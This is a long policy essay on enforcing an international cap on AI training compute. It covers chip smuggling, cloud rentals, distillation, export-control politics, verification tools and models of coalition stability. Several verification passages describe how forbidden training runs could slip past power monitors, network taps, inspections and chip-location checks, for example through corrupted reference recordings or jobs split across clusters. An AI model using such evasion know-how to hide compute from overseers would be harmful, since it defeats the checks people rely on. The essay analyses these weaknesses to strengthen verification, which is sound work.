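Two cases make up about nine tenths of the listed diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly newer, faster models, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. US authorities are still investigating. If Megaspeed could account for the missing chips,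 the listed total would fall by almost 40%.

Other estimates share a source, so they don't provide independent support. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's grey-market calculation uses part of the CNAS model. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical seller handles, the error would affect all three estimates.

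Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median estimate. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, and not every server contains AI chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling, but the gap is large and is on the route that investigators already suspected.

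A partial coalition is weak here because its rules don't apply in the country where the chips end up. Selling restricted chips isn't a crime in China, so buyers have little to fear. Using Chinese government records, C4ADS (2026) found that universities and research institutes had acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts with companies that lacked the usual credentials. The quantity is tiny, but the buyers were public institutions and the purchases were on record.

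Countries along the route have started to help, though late. In November 2026, Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false export declarations, and Malaysia said it was looking into whether chips had been re-exported. According to Tang, the US Commerce Department had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company only in June 2025. If the missing chips reached one Chinese developer, that developer could have completed several training runs of 10^26 FLOP during the investigations.

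Tighter export rules can also increase smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. It attributes part of the rise to the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20, which made legal chips scarcer and led more buyers to turn to illegal ones.

### Renting chips and copying models

Chinese developers can train models on chips abroad instead of importing them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia servers there and take the finished models back. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Malaysia's government was checking the story.

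This kind of renting was mostly legal. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and US officials reaffirmed that rule in May 2026 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from someone else. Tang and Tran call cloud access a "path of least resistance", and estimates of what Chinese companies rent abroad reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2026. According to Technopolis News (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad.

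The US government restricted chip rentals on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence by February 17, 2027, or risk losing access to additional chips. Officials will judge each application on its merits. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social networks.

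The rule also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US-based companies that buy for their own sites there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Governments that tolerate evasion face import restrictions or worse treatment under US export law. This is a mild form of the coercion that the MIRI team expects a coalition to use against countries outside it.

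Nobody can yet judge whether the rule works. One likely difficulty is that customers can split a large job among many rentals. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute noted that if a developer could spread a run over ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower, which would subject many ordinary customers to checks. Chips inside the United States raise separate legal questions. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, but the Senate has not.

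Even so, a coalition should worry more about smuggled chips than rented ones, because a host country can quickly cut off a renter's access, but chips smuggled into China are hard to recover.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, gets around chip controls because only the answers cross the border. The company that owns the stronger model can forbid distillation and close suspicious accounts, but it first has to tell distillers from ordinary heavy users. A distiller still needs chips, though far fewer than the original developer used, and its model usually ends up somewhat weaker than the one it copied.

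Export controls make this leak worse over time because members keep training stronger models, which give outsiders more to copy. Under a universal compute limit, members would stop at the limit too, so the best model available for copying would improve only as fast as algorithms did.

### Rare earths and the price of enforcement

China supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, metals that makers of cars, magnets and chips depend on. In April 2025, it began requiring licences to export several of them, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

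That September, the US government extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one. China announced wider rare-earth controls in October. Weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce, with each side suspending some of its measures. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the American ownership rule for a year from November 10, 2025.

In the four-player model, U can still withhold its designs after this kind of retaliation, but C makes withholding so harmful to U that U may prefer to supply them. The model leaves out preferences, so it gives U the same power to force the limit before and after C retaliates. The dispute also involved tariffs, so it can't show how much China would have done over chips alone. But the ownership rule was itself an export control, and the United States set it aside as part of a bargain.

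Fear of another round may have slowed enforcement since. In November 2026, the Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump was guessing at his motives, but the two departments plainly disagreed. When the Commerce Department published the rule on renting, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A model that treats a state as a single player leaves out such divisions within a government.

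Retaliation didn't stop the rule, which the US government released days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction". Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders left the chip dispute unresolved. The truce expires on January 10, 2027.

Any coalition that leaves out the main supplier of something its members need is exposed in the same way. Mines, refineries and stockpiles in friendly countries therefore help such a coalition enforce a limit on training compute.

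### The Pax Silica declaration

Partly for that reason, the United States has tried to turn its separate arrangements into a group through Pax Silica, an initiative it leads to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. On November 15, 2026, the State Department announced that ten countries had signed the initiative's San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

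*India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (PTI, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour. They are concerned that hostile actors could gain a military or intelligence advantage from key technologies, according to *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (Jiji Press, 2026).

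The most detailed account of the AI supply-chain security declaration is *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The State Department proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policies, uses of AI in key industries, supply-chain cooperation, supply-chain security centres, and the security and resilience of technology. The declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and no binding rules on exports to China, and each member still decides what to sell.

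Two chokepoints in the chip supply chain, Taiwan (home of TSMC) and the Netherlands (home of ASML), were not among the ten signatories. US officials expected the Netherlands to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. The Commission hadn't obtained authority from EU governments in time. Some of those governments found terms such as "sensitive technology" too broad and feared that the United States would use them to press for new restrictions. They had reason to be wary, since the abandoned framework of January 2025 had limited chip sales to some EU countries.

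Singapore signed on November 15, and four days later US exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips there. Signing evidently doesn't yet earn a country much trust from the others.

The group could still matter for a compute limit. It includes the leading chip designers, the main makers of high-bandwidth memory and some of the countries where data centres are growing fastest. If its members wanted a common control list, they could negotiate it there. So far they have agreed to protect the supply chain, which is a different aim from restricting what anyone trains.

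### Did the controls slow China or spur it on?

The prices Chinese companies have been willing to pay for chips are better evidence that export controls slowed China than the quantity of chips they have. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. China has a small share of the world's AI compute and Huawei's output is low, but those facts don't show how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market.

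Legal chips were expensive too. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $80,000 each. The servers in the Supermicro case cost under $18,000 per H100-equivalent. This comparison exaggerates the extra cost, because the H20 has plenty of memory and buyers valued it more for running models than for training them. But companies that could buy freely would hardly have chosen the H20.

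The argument that the controls led China to replace American chips with its own is based on how China responded when the controls were eased. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News, thinks Beijing turned away H200s because it would rather build demand for Chinese chips. Chinese designers now have more than half of their home market. Tang and Tran also conclude that the offer of H200s did not change China's drive to supply itself. They warn that each new monitoring condition can shorten the period in which American suppliers have any influence.

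It's less clear that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. China set up a national fund to invest in its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began. Its refusal of H200s may mean either that it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway or that three years of denial had taught its government not to rely on American supplies. No other country of China's size went without controls, so there is nothing to compare it with.

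The evidence supports both readings, but over different periods. Until now, the controls have deprived China of far more computing power than its own industry has replaced. Its leading developers apparently still go to some trouble to train on Nvidia's chips, which they wouldn't do if the local ones were as good. But each Chinese factory and design team that becomes competitive permanently removes some of the coalition's leverage. Export controls therefore give a coalition a limited number of years, and it needs a plan for using them.

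The members also have not agreed on what the controls are for. Tang and Tran find it unclear whether the United States wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions in which it develops. Record smuggling might be tolerable if the aim is to slow China, but it would defeat a policy of capping China's capability.

### From one rival to everyone

A coalition that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate substantial leakage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock, and the United States has kept its lead. Enforcing a compute limit would require much less leakage. The coalition would have to keep the smuggled share below about 0.15%, a twentieth of the present level, to prevent outsiders from completing even one run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, assuming they had no other source of chips.

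The controls have also required little of their members. Nvidia and its competitors lost sales, and the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule on renting to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion next year. But no American developer has had to cancel a training run. Members accepted these losses because they hoped to stay ahead of China, and they would not have that motive for a limit that also held them back. Four years of denying chips to a rival are therefore very weak evidence of whether the same governments would restrain their own companies.

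A general limit on training compute might work better than export controls in some ways. China has resisted a policy that singles it out, and it might object less to a rule that applied equally to the United States. The members could also cut chip production. At present, chip companies make as many chips as they can sell, and the coalition tries to keep a few per cent of a rapidly growing supply from being diverted. But if China stayed outside the agreement, it would have more to gain from smuggling than it does now, because a large training run could put it ahead of developers who had agreed not to exceed the limit.

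China has been the target of the export controls throughout, so we can't learn from them how a limit would work with China as a member. If China enforced the limit at home, selling smuggled chips could become a crime at both ends of the route, and a Chinese developer that rented a cluster in Malaysia would have to hide it from two governments instead of one.

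## Checking that members keep to the limit

Two governments can stop a forbidden training run only if one of them finds out about it in time. Basic coalition logic does not model what players know, but a plan to respond to a breach works only if the players carrying it out can tell a breach from compliance.

### Having a move that works and knowing which one it is

Suppose a member state has a large data centre that is either serving customers, as the agreement allows, or carrying out a forbidden training run. The other members can cut the site off or leave it alone. They want to stop any forbidden run without stopping lawful work.

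| | G cuts off the site | G leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| M complies | Lawful work stops, so p fails | p holds |
| M breaches | p holds | The run finishes, so p fails |

Each state has a move that works, so [G]p is true in both, and G knows this. But if G can't tell which state it is in, it can only guess which move to make.

Epistemic coalition logic adds a record of which states each player can't tell apart. A player knows a statement if it is true in every state that the player can't distinguish from the real one. Similarly, a group's pooled knowledge consists of whatever is true in every state that its members can't rule out between them. Two claims about G then differ only in the order of their parts:

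- G knows that some move works: for every state G can't rule out, there is a joint move that secures p.
- G knows which move works: there is a joint move that secures p in every state G can't rule out.

In the example, the first claim is true and the second is false. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, write the second as H_G p and call it know-how. Their illustration is a traveller at a fork who knows that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (2017) points out that the original system of Ågotnes and Alechina places no knowledge requirement on strategies, so [G]p can be true there even when G would have to guess.

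Any test that can tell the two states apart gives G the know-how it lacks. The evidence may already be scattered among the coalition's members. Ågotnes and Alechina's logic can express the claim that a group can turn its pooled knowledge into something every member knows. That claim may be false of a real alliance, for example if one member won't share satellite images because they would reveal how good its cameras are.

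How much G needs to know depends on what it wants. If G cared only about preventing forbidden runs, cutting off the site would work in both states, and G wouldn't need to know anything about M's behaviour. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reaches a similar conclusion about the present. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better verification tools would let the data centres reopen. On this view, a coalition could enforce a limit without good verification, but it would have to give up much more, because data centres that could otherwise run would stay shut.

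### What the members have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions. Is each declared use of compute what its owner says it is? Do the declared models have the properties the rules require? Does a known data centre have large uses that its owner did not declare? Does anyone have an undeclared large data centre, or a large, scattered collection of undeclared chips? For a compute limit, the second question is mostly arithmetic. The last two are the hardest, and even a perfect check of the declared work would not answer them.

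Their proposals cover activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. These proposals fit a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but a 100-day run at the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold needs only about 290 H100s.

A limit on training is harder to verify than a complete ban. Under a ban, an inspector only has to confirm that the chips are doing inference, which means running existing models. Under a limit, some training is legal, so the inspector has to add up how much compute went into each model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls measuring training arguably more demanding than checking for inference alone, and cautions against putting nearly all technical and political effort into the latter.

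### From chip registries to informants

| Check | What it can establish | Readiness | Needs the owner's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and data-centre declarations | Who should have which chips, and where | Paper records could start now; remote location checks need better security | Partly: suppliers can record sales themselves |
| Inspection | How many chips a site has, of what kind, and whether anyone has tampered with them | Usable almost immediately | Yes |
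| Power and network monitoring | Whether chips are doing something other than the declared work | Laboratory tests and pilots | Yes, in practice |
| Recomputing samples | Whether recorded work matches its description | Pilots | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any kind of breach | Ready, but of unknown reliability | Interviews yes, whistleblowers no |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites, false declarations | In use, but of unknown reliability | No |

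MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 digest of a longer survey, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain has few suppliers. A registry of chips already sold depends on what their owners declare, and its records go out of date, as the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites suggest. A chip could also report its position by exchanging signals with several distant servers, since the delays show roughly where it is. MIRI warns that current chip security wouldn't stop a well-resourced attacker from faking the position.

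Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras with today's technology. MIRI compares this to the visits under the START nuclear treaties. But occasional visits are better at catching slow activities than fast ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take Colossus 2 less than three days, so an inspector who came on one random day a month would have about a one-in-ten chance of arriving while it was under way. Inspectors therefore also need records or instruments that cover the days between visits.

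Power use is one thing an instrument can record. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil outside an AI chip to measure the current it drew over 23.4 hours, while the chip sat idle, trained a model or ran one. Kimpson built a monitor by fitting a statistical model to readings from permitted work alone, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

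The same monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 separate monitors would raise about 2,700 false alarms a day, so a large site would need some way to combine their readings. A more serious weakness is that the monitor relies on a recording of what permitted work looks like. An incomplete recording causes constant alarms that everyone notices, but a corrupt one can cause the monitor to miss hidden training while appearing to work normally.

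Devices called network taps can copy the traffic between chips for comparison with the owner's declaration. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so a limit on connection speed could also prevent some of them, as MIRI notes.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines these taps with recomputation, in a design meant for rival states and existing data centres:

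1. Taps record the traffic, and the owner declares what work produced it.
2. The owner commits to the records in a way that prevents later changes but doesn't reveal their contents.
3. The verifier chooses some records at random.
4. Each side supplies computers that it trusts, isolated from outside networks. These repeat the chosen work, and the two sides compare the results.

The random sampling in Cankaya's overview reduces the computation needed for checking. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that rechecking 3,200 pieces of text from a model with 100 billion active weights takes 3.8 × 10^18 operations. One H100 at 40% utilization could do that in under three hours. If one record in a thousand were false, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of including at least one false record. If only one in ten thousand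 were false, the chance would be 27%.

That estimate is for inference, and sampling can't reveal unrecorded work. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the declared total of computing with the amount implied by the site's power use.

Mathematical proofs might eventually replace some of the recomputation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and later prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they mature.

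Using informants requires no new technology. A large training run involves many people, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and well established by precedent, but the success of these methods depends on how many people take part in a breach, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A state can also use its own intelligence services without anyone's permission. Others find it harder to check what those services report, so a government may be convinced of a breach and still be unable to convince its partners.

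### How soon the technical checks could work

The most thorough case for optimism comes from a University of Oxford study published in July 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing at the time, but could after five years of serious effort. They reached this conclusion under four assumptions that make the task harder:

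- Developers can train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of compute produces much more capable models.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

The first assumption means that verification must cover even small data centres, and the last two mean that inspectors can't read everything. The study therefore proposes a neutral data centre, built and guarded jointly by the parties, where approved programs would examine each side's data and release only the verdict. To show that the data are genuine, each side's own data centres would produce commitments as they worked, using either security features already built into some chips or new devices in the network.

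Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices to new features on the chips. They think states could design and install the devices in as little as several months, whereas chips with new features would need several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's compute. Inspectors also cannot check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival would have to trust the manufacturer.

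Baker and colleagues are more cautious about both kinds of hardware. They found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but they expect violators to be able to get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The two studies are compatible because both describe what could exist after an effort that had barely begun. The Oxford timetable makes pessimistic assumptions about the difficulty of the task, but it assumes that governments want verification enough to build it.

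MIRI's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), is closer to Baker's view. Its 2026 digest still lists better algorithms, training across many sites and the difficulty of classifying a hostile owner's workloads as core problems. The digest therefore treats secure chips and trusted computing facilities as research priorities, and in-person inspection as the option available now.

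Two hardware projects have begun to test these ideas. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the checks, controls Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

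A rack holds at most a few dozen such chips, and a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000, so neither pilot can show that the methods work at full scale. Lucid's arrangement is still the more informative kind of test, because people who design a monitor are poorly placed to find its weaknesses. Amodo makes verification hardware, which is a reason to give its confidence in the field less weight than the red team's findings.

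### Accounting for a developer's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and what code and data it used. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals.

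In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research that makes AI more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. The rest is used for safeguards or sits idle. The hardest step is sorting the jobs into these categories, because much research improves both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen count any job that increases capability as capability research. They would have the company describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category so that outsiders could judge the sorting.

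Dean and Larsen argue that this baseline is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might hide work from them. The figures could also become less accurate without anyone lying, if employees gave jobs that were hard to classify the more convenient label. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

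An error of 6% is small enough to distinguish a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research from one that uses 20%, but it is far too large for checking a limit on single training runs. If the error is a share of total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could have 60,000 unaccounted for, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Google, with an estimated five million, could have 300,000 unaccounted for, enough for ten such runs. The logs would have to show each large job as well as roughly correct totals.

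There is a good reason to count research compute as well as training compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that if a rule delays only training runs, developers will keep improving their algorithms and accumulate advances they haven't yet used. Progress could then jump when the rule ends, or a rival could steal the advances in the meantime. Lifland also notes that an auditor who sees only part of a company's compute can't rule out forbidden work on the rest, so any account of how chips are used must come with an inventory of them.

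### Combining imperfect checks

No single check is reliable enough, so most proposals combine several. Suppose that inspection, power monitoring and recomputation would each catch 60% of forbidden runs in time, and that intelligence would catch 50%. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all four miss a run is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2%

Now suppose that 30% of forbidden runs take place at sites that none of the three data-centre checks reaches. For each check still to catch 60% of all runs, it must catch 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%, of the runs at the other sites. The chance that all four checks miss a run becomes

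(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.143³) × 0.5 ≈ 15.1%

Each check is exactly as good as before, yet almost five times as many runs escape.

| Checks in use | Runs missed if failures are independent | Runs missed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One data-centre check | 40% | 40% |
| Three data-centre checks | 6.4% | 30.2% |
| Three, plus intelligence | 3.2% | 15.1% |
| Four, plus intelligence | 1.3% | 15.0% |
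| Three, plus intelligence and an equally good, independent informant network | 1.6% | 7.6% |

When the data-centre checks share the same blind spot, adding a fourth barely reduces the number of missed runs, while adding a second source of information from outside the data centre halves it. A coalition that can fund only one more check should therefore look at what its existing checks have in common.

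The six layers in Baker and colleagues' proposal use different technologies, and they call the layers "largely independent". But two monitors that rely on the same corrupt reference recording would fail together, and so would several devices from one compromised supplier. Harack and colleagues suggest running parallel schemes that depend on different trusted components. Cankaya's use of computers from both sides follows the same principle.

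More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 sites are open to inspection, one of them is breaking the rules, and each of the three data-centre checks wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. If the checks' errors are independent and the coalition acts on any flag, it will accuse about 142 innocent sites. If it waits until two checks flag the same site, it will accuse only about seven, but its chance of catching the violator will fall from 94% to 65%. A sensible coalition would respond to a first flag with a closer inspection rather than a penalty.

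None of these combinations gives the coalition know-how in the logic's strict sense, because some chance of error always remains, but they can make a breach risky. Whether a 15% chance of escaping detection is low enough depends on how much the violator would gain from a breach and lose if caught.

### Watching countries that have not agreed

The most precise checks all need the owner's cooperation. Kimpson notes that outsiders can measure a chip's current without the operator's help, but someone still has to place the measuring coil beside the hardware and obtain an honest recording of permitted work. Members of an agreement can accept such intrusions in return for the same access to the other members. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that checks must not compromise a system's security or reveal its owner's commercial secrets.

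A non-member has not accepted any such bargain. The coalition can still watch it through satellites, trade records, defectors and spies. Harack and colleagues expect these methods to show roughly what a state is investing in chips and power, but they doubt that even very capable intelligence agencies could reliably track every computation in a rival's data centres.

Cottier and Bye's estimate of computing capacity at Huawei's Horinger campus illustrates the remaining uncertainty. The gap between the top and bottom of their range is more than three times the capacity needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. There is further uncertainty about what the chips are doing.

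A coalition can hope to verify that its members comply with the limit, but it can mostly verify only that a non-member has the capacity to break the limit, not whether it is doing so. G faces this uncertainty in the two-state example. The coalition must either act against the capacity itself, which would also hinder lawful work, or wait for evidence that may arrive after the training run has finished. A non-member that wanted to avoid sanctions could reduce the uncertainty by inviting inspectors to particular sites without joining the agreement.

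## Why members stay or leave, and how past agreements treated outsiders

Coalition logic treats a group as a single actor, regardless of what its members prefer. Heitzig (2026) notes in *Does the grand coalition form?* that this leaves out the group's internal politics, and that a real member that can't leave an agreement may still fail to honour it. A group of states that could enforce a compute limit will therefore do so only if each member prefers staying to leaving.

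### Internal and external stability

A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 paper by d'Aspremont and colleagues on price-fixing cartels. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce, so they last only if members want to keep them. The same would be true of a compute limit agreed between states.

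Suppose ten equal states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 10, but its restraint gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. If m states restrain their developers, each of these members gets 3m − 10 and each outsider gets 3m.

| States that restrain | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
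| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0, because the other three would stop |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | No outsiders | 27 |

A group of four is the smallest whose members gain. It is internally stable because if one member left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop restraining themselves too, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 2. It is also externally stable because an outsider gets 12 without restraining itself and would get only 5 by joining.

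A group of five is unstable because each member earns 5 by staying and 12 by leaving while the other four continue. Larger groups are also unstable, because a state that leaves saves 10 and loses only 3 in benefits. If all ten states restrained themselves, they would gain 200 in total. The stable group of four produces only 80, and 72 of that goes to the six states outside it.

More realistic models give similar numbers. Grabisch and colleagues report that typically only two or three countries join in the founding studies. With a common type of cost and benefit curves, no more than four join, however many countries there are.

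*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick, in which members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, although doing less also hurts them. The threat has to be credible. If the other three states in the example had passed laws that bound them to continue, a member could leave the group of four and get 9 instead of 2. Small coalitions of this kind hold together because their members are ready to go back to what they gave up, which for a compute limit means large training runs.

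A penalty on outsiders removes the incentive to leave if it exceeds 7, the gain from leaving. With a penalty of 8, a state that left the full group would get 27 − 8 = 19 instead of 20, so even full membership is stable. But the penalty doesn't start a coalition, because a few states have to restrain at a loss before there is anyone to impose it. Grabisch and colleagues find that a charge for leaving can also enlarge the stable group in their own model.

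Punishing a state that leaves may also hurt the members that punish it. Suppose one of the ten states leaves. Each of the other nine now earns 17 instead of 20, and would lose another 2 by punishing it. If the punishment soon brings the state back, they return to 20 and punishing it was worthwhile. If they expect it to stay out anyway, they do better not to punish it. A state that foresees this can leave without fear of punishment.

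### What a leaver expects the others to do

So far, each state has looked only one step ahead. A farsighted state would also ask whether its exit might lead others to leave. Grabisch and colleagues credit this idea to Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, who saw it as a compromise between assuming that the other members all stay and assuming that the coalition collapses.

Applied to the ten states, with only the final size of the group counting, the test makes a group of eight stable as well as a group of four:

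- From five, six or seven members, states keep leaving until four remain. A member of a group of seven earns 11 and would get 12 as an outsider to the final four, so it leaves.
- From eight members, one exit would also set off others until four remained. A member earns 14 and would end up with 12, so it stays.
- From nine or ten members, exits stop at eight. A member of the full group earns 20 and would get 24 outside, so it leaves.

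Two states can therefore free-ride on the other eight, but a third can't without halving the coalition. If every state expected a single exit to end the agreement, all ten would stay, because a leaver would get nothing instead of 20.

Heitzig's model comes close to that last assumption. Players may sign agreements that contain earlier ones, as when two linked carbon markets join with a third. Every party must consent to sign an agreement, but a single party may be able to cancel it, which ends it for everyone along with any larger agreement built on it. Heitzig proves that under these rules, an agreement that covers all players lasts once reached, whether or not the players are patient.

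The proof doesn't cover one member leaving while the rest continue, which is what breaks up the larger groups in the ten-state example. It therefore supports a treaty that lapses when anyone withdraws. Such a treaty gives each member a strong reason to stay, but it also lets one determined member end the limit for everybody by leaving.

Reaching a universal agreement is harder than keeping it. Heitzig proves that players will reach one if there are only three of them, if they are impatient enough, or if each prefers any universal agreement to any partial one. In other cases, it is an open problem whether players could form and dissolve smaller agreements forever. Patience can make agreement harder, because a patient player loses little by waiting and can hold out for a better share.

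The parties in the model divide the gains relative to their situation when they sign, so those who dislike the current starting point have a reason to delay. A state that is behind in AI may likewise want to catch up before it accepts a compute limit, and by then the former leader may object to the new terms. Heitzig also assumes that the winners can compensate the losers without limit, but money may not be enough for a government that thinks it is giving up military superiority.

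### When one breach is enough

In the ten-state example, each additional state that shows restraint does some good. But many supporters of a compute limit fear that one training run anywhere could produce a system that nobody can control. If so, restraint by nine states out of ten might achieve nothing.

Suppose each state gets 30 if all ten restrain and nothing if even one doesn't, and restraining still reduces a state's payoff by 10. Each state still nets 20 when all restrain, but a state that leaves now gets 0 instead of 27. This removes the temptation to free-ride, but each state now has to trust the others, because a state that restrains while another breaches the limit loses 10.

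A state will therefore restrain itself only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that all nine others will. If it thinks the others are equally likely to do so and will decide independently, it must be more than 88.5% confident in each, since 0.885^9 is about one third. With 20 states and the same payoffs, it would need about 94% confidence in each.

Economists call this a coordination game. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports that people in experiments are likely to cooperate in such games, especially when they can talk and observe each other. But when they don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, they again have an incentive to free-ride. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value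 before people act together.

The equivalent for AI would be the amount of training compute that produces a dangerous model. Proposed and existing thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 100, and better algorithms keep changing the true figure. The experiments involved small groups playing for money, so the percentages won't carry over exactly, but estimates of the AI threshold are nowhere near that precise. Fear of a catastrophe may not even help cooperation. In the climate model of *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), the threat of a tipping point that may occur at random strengthens free-riding and shrinks the coalition.

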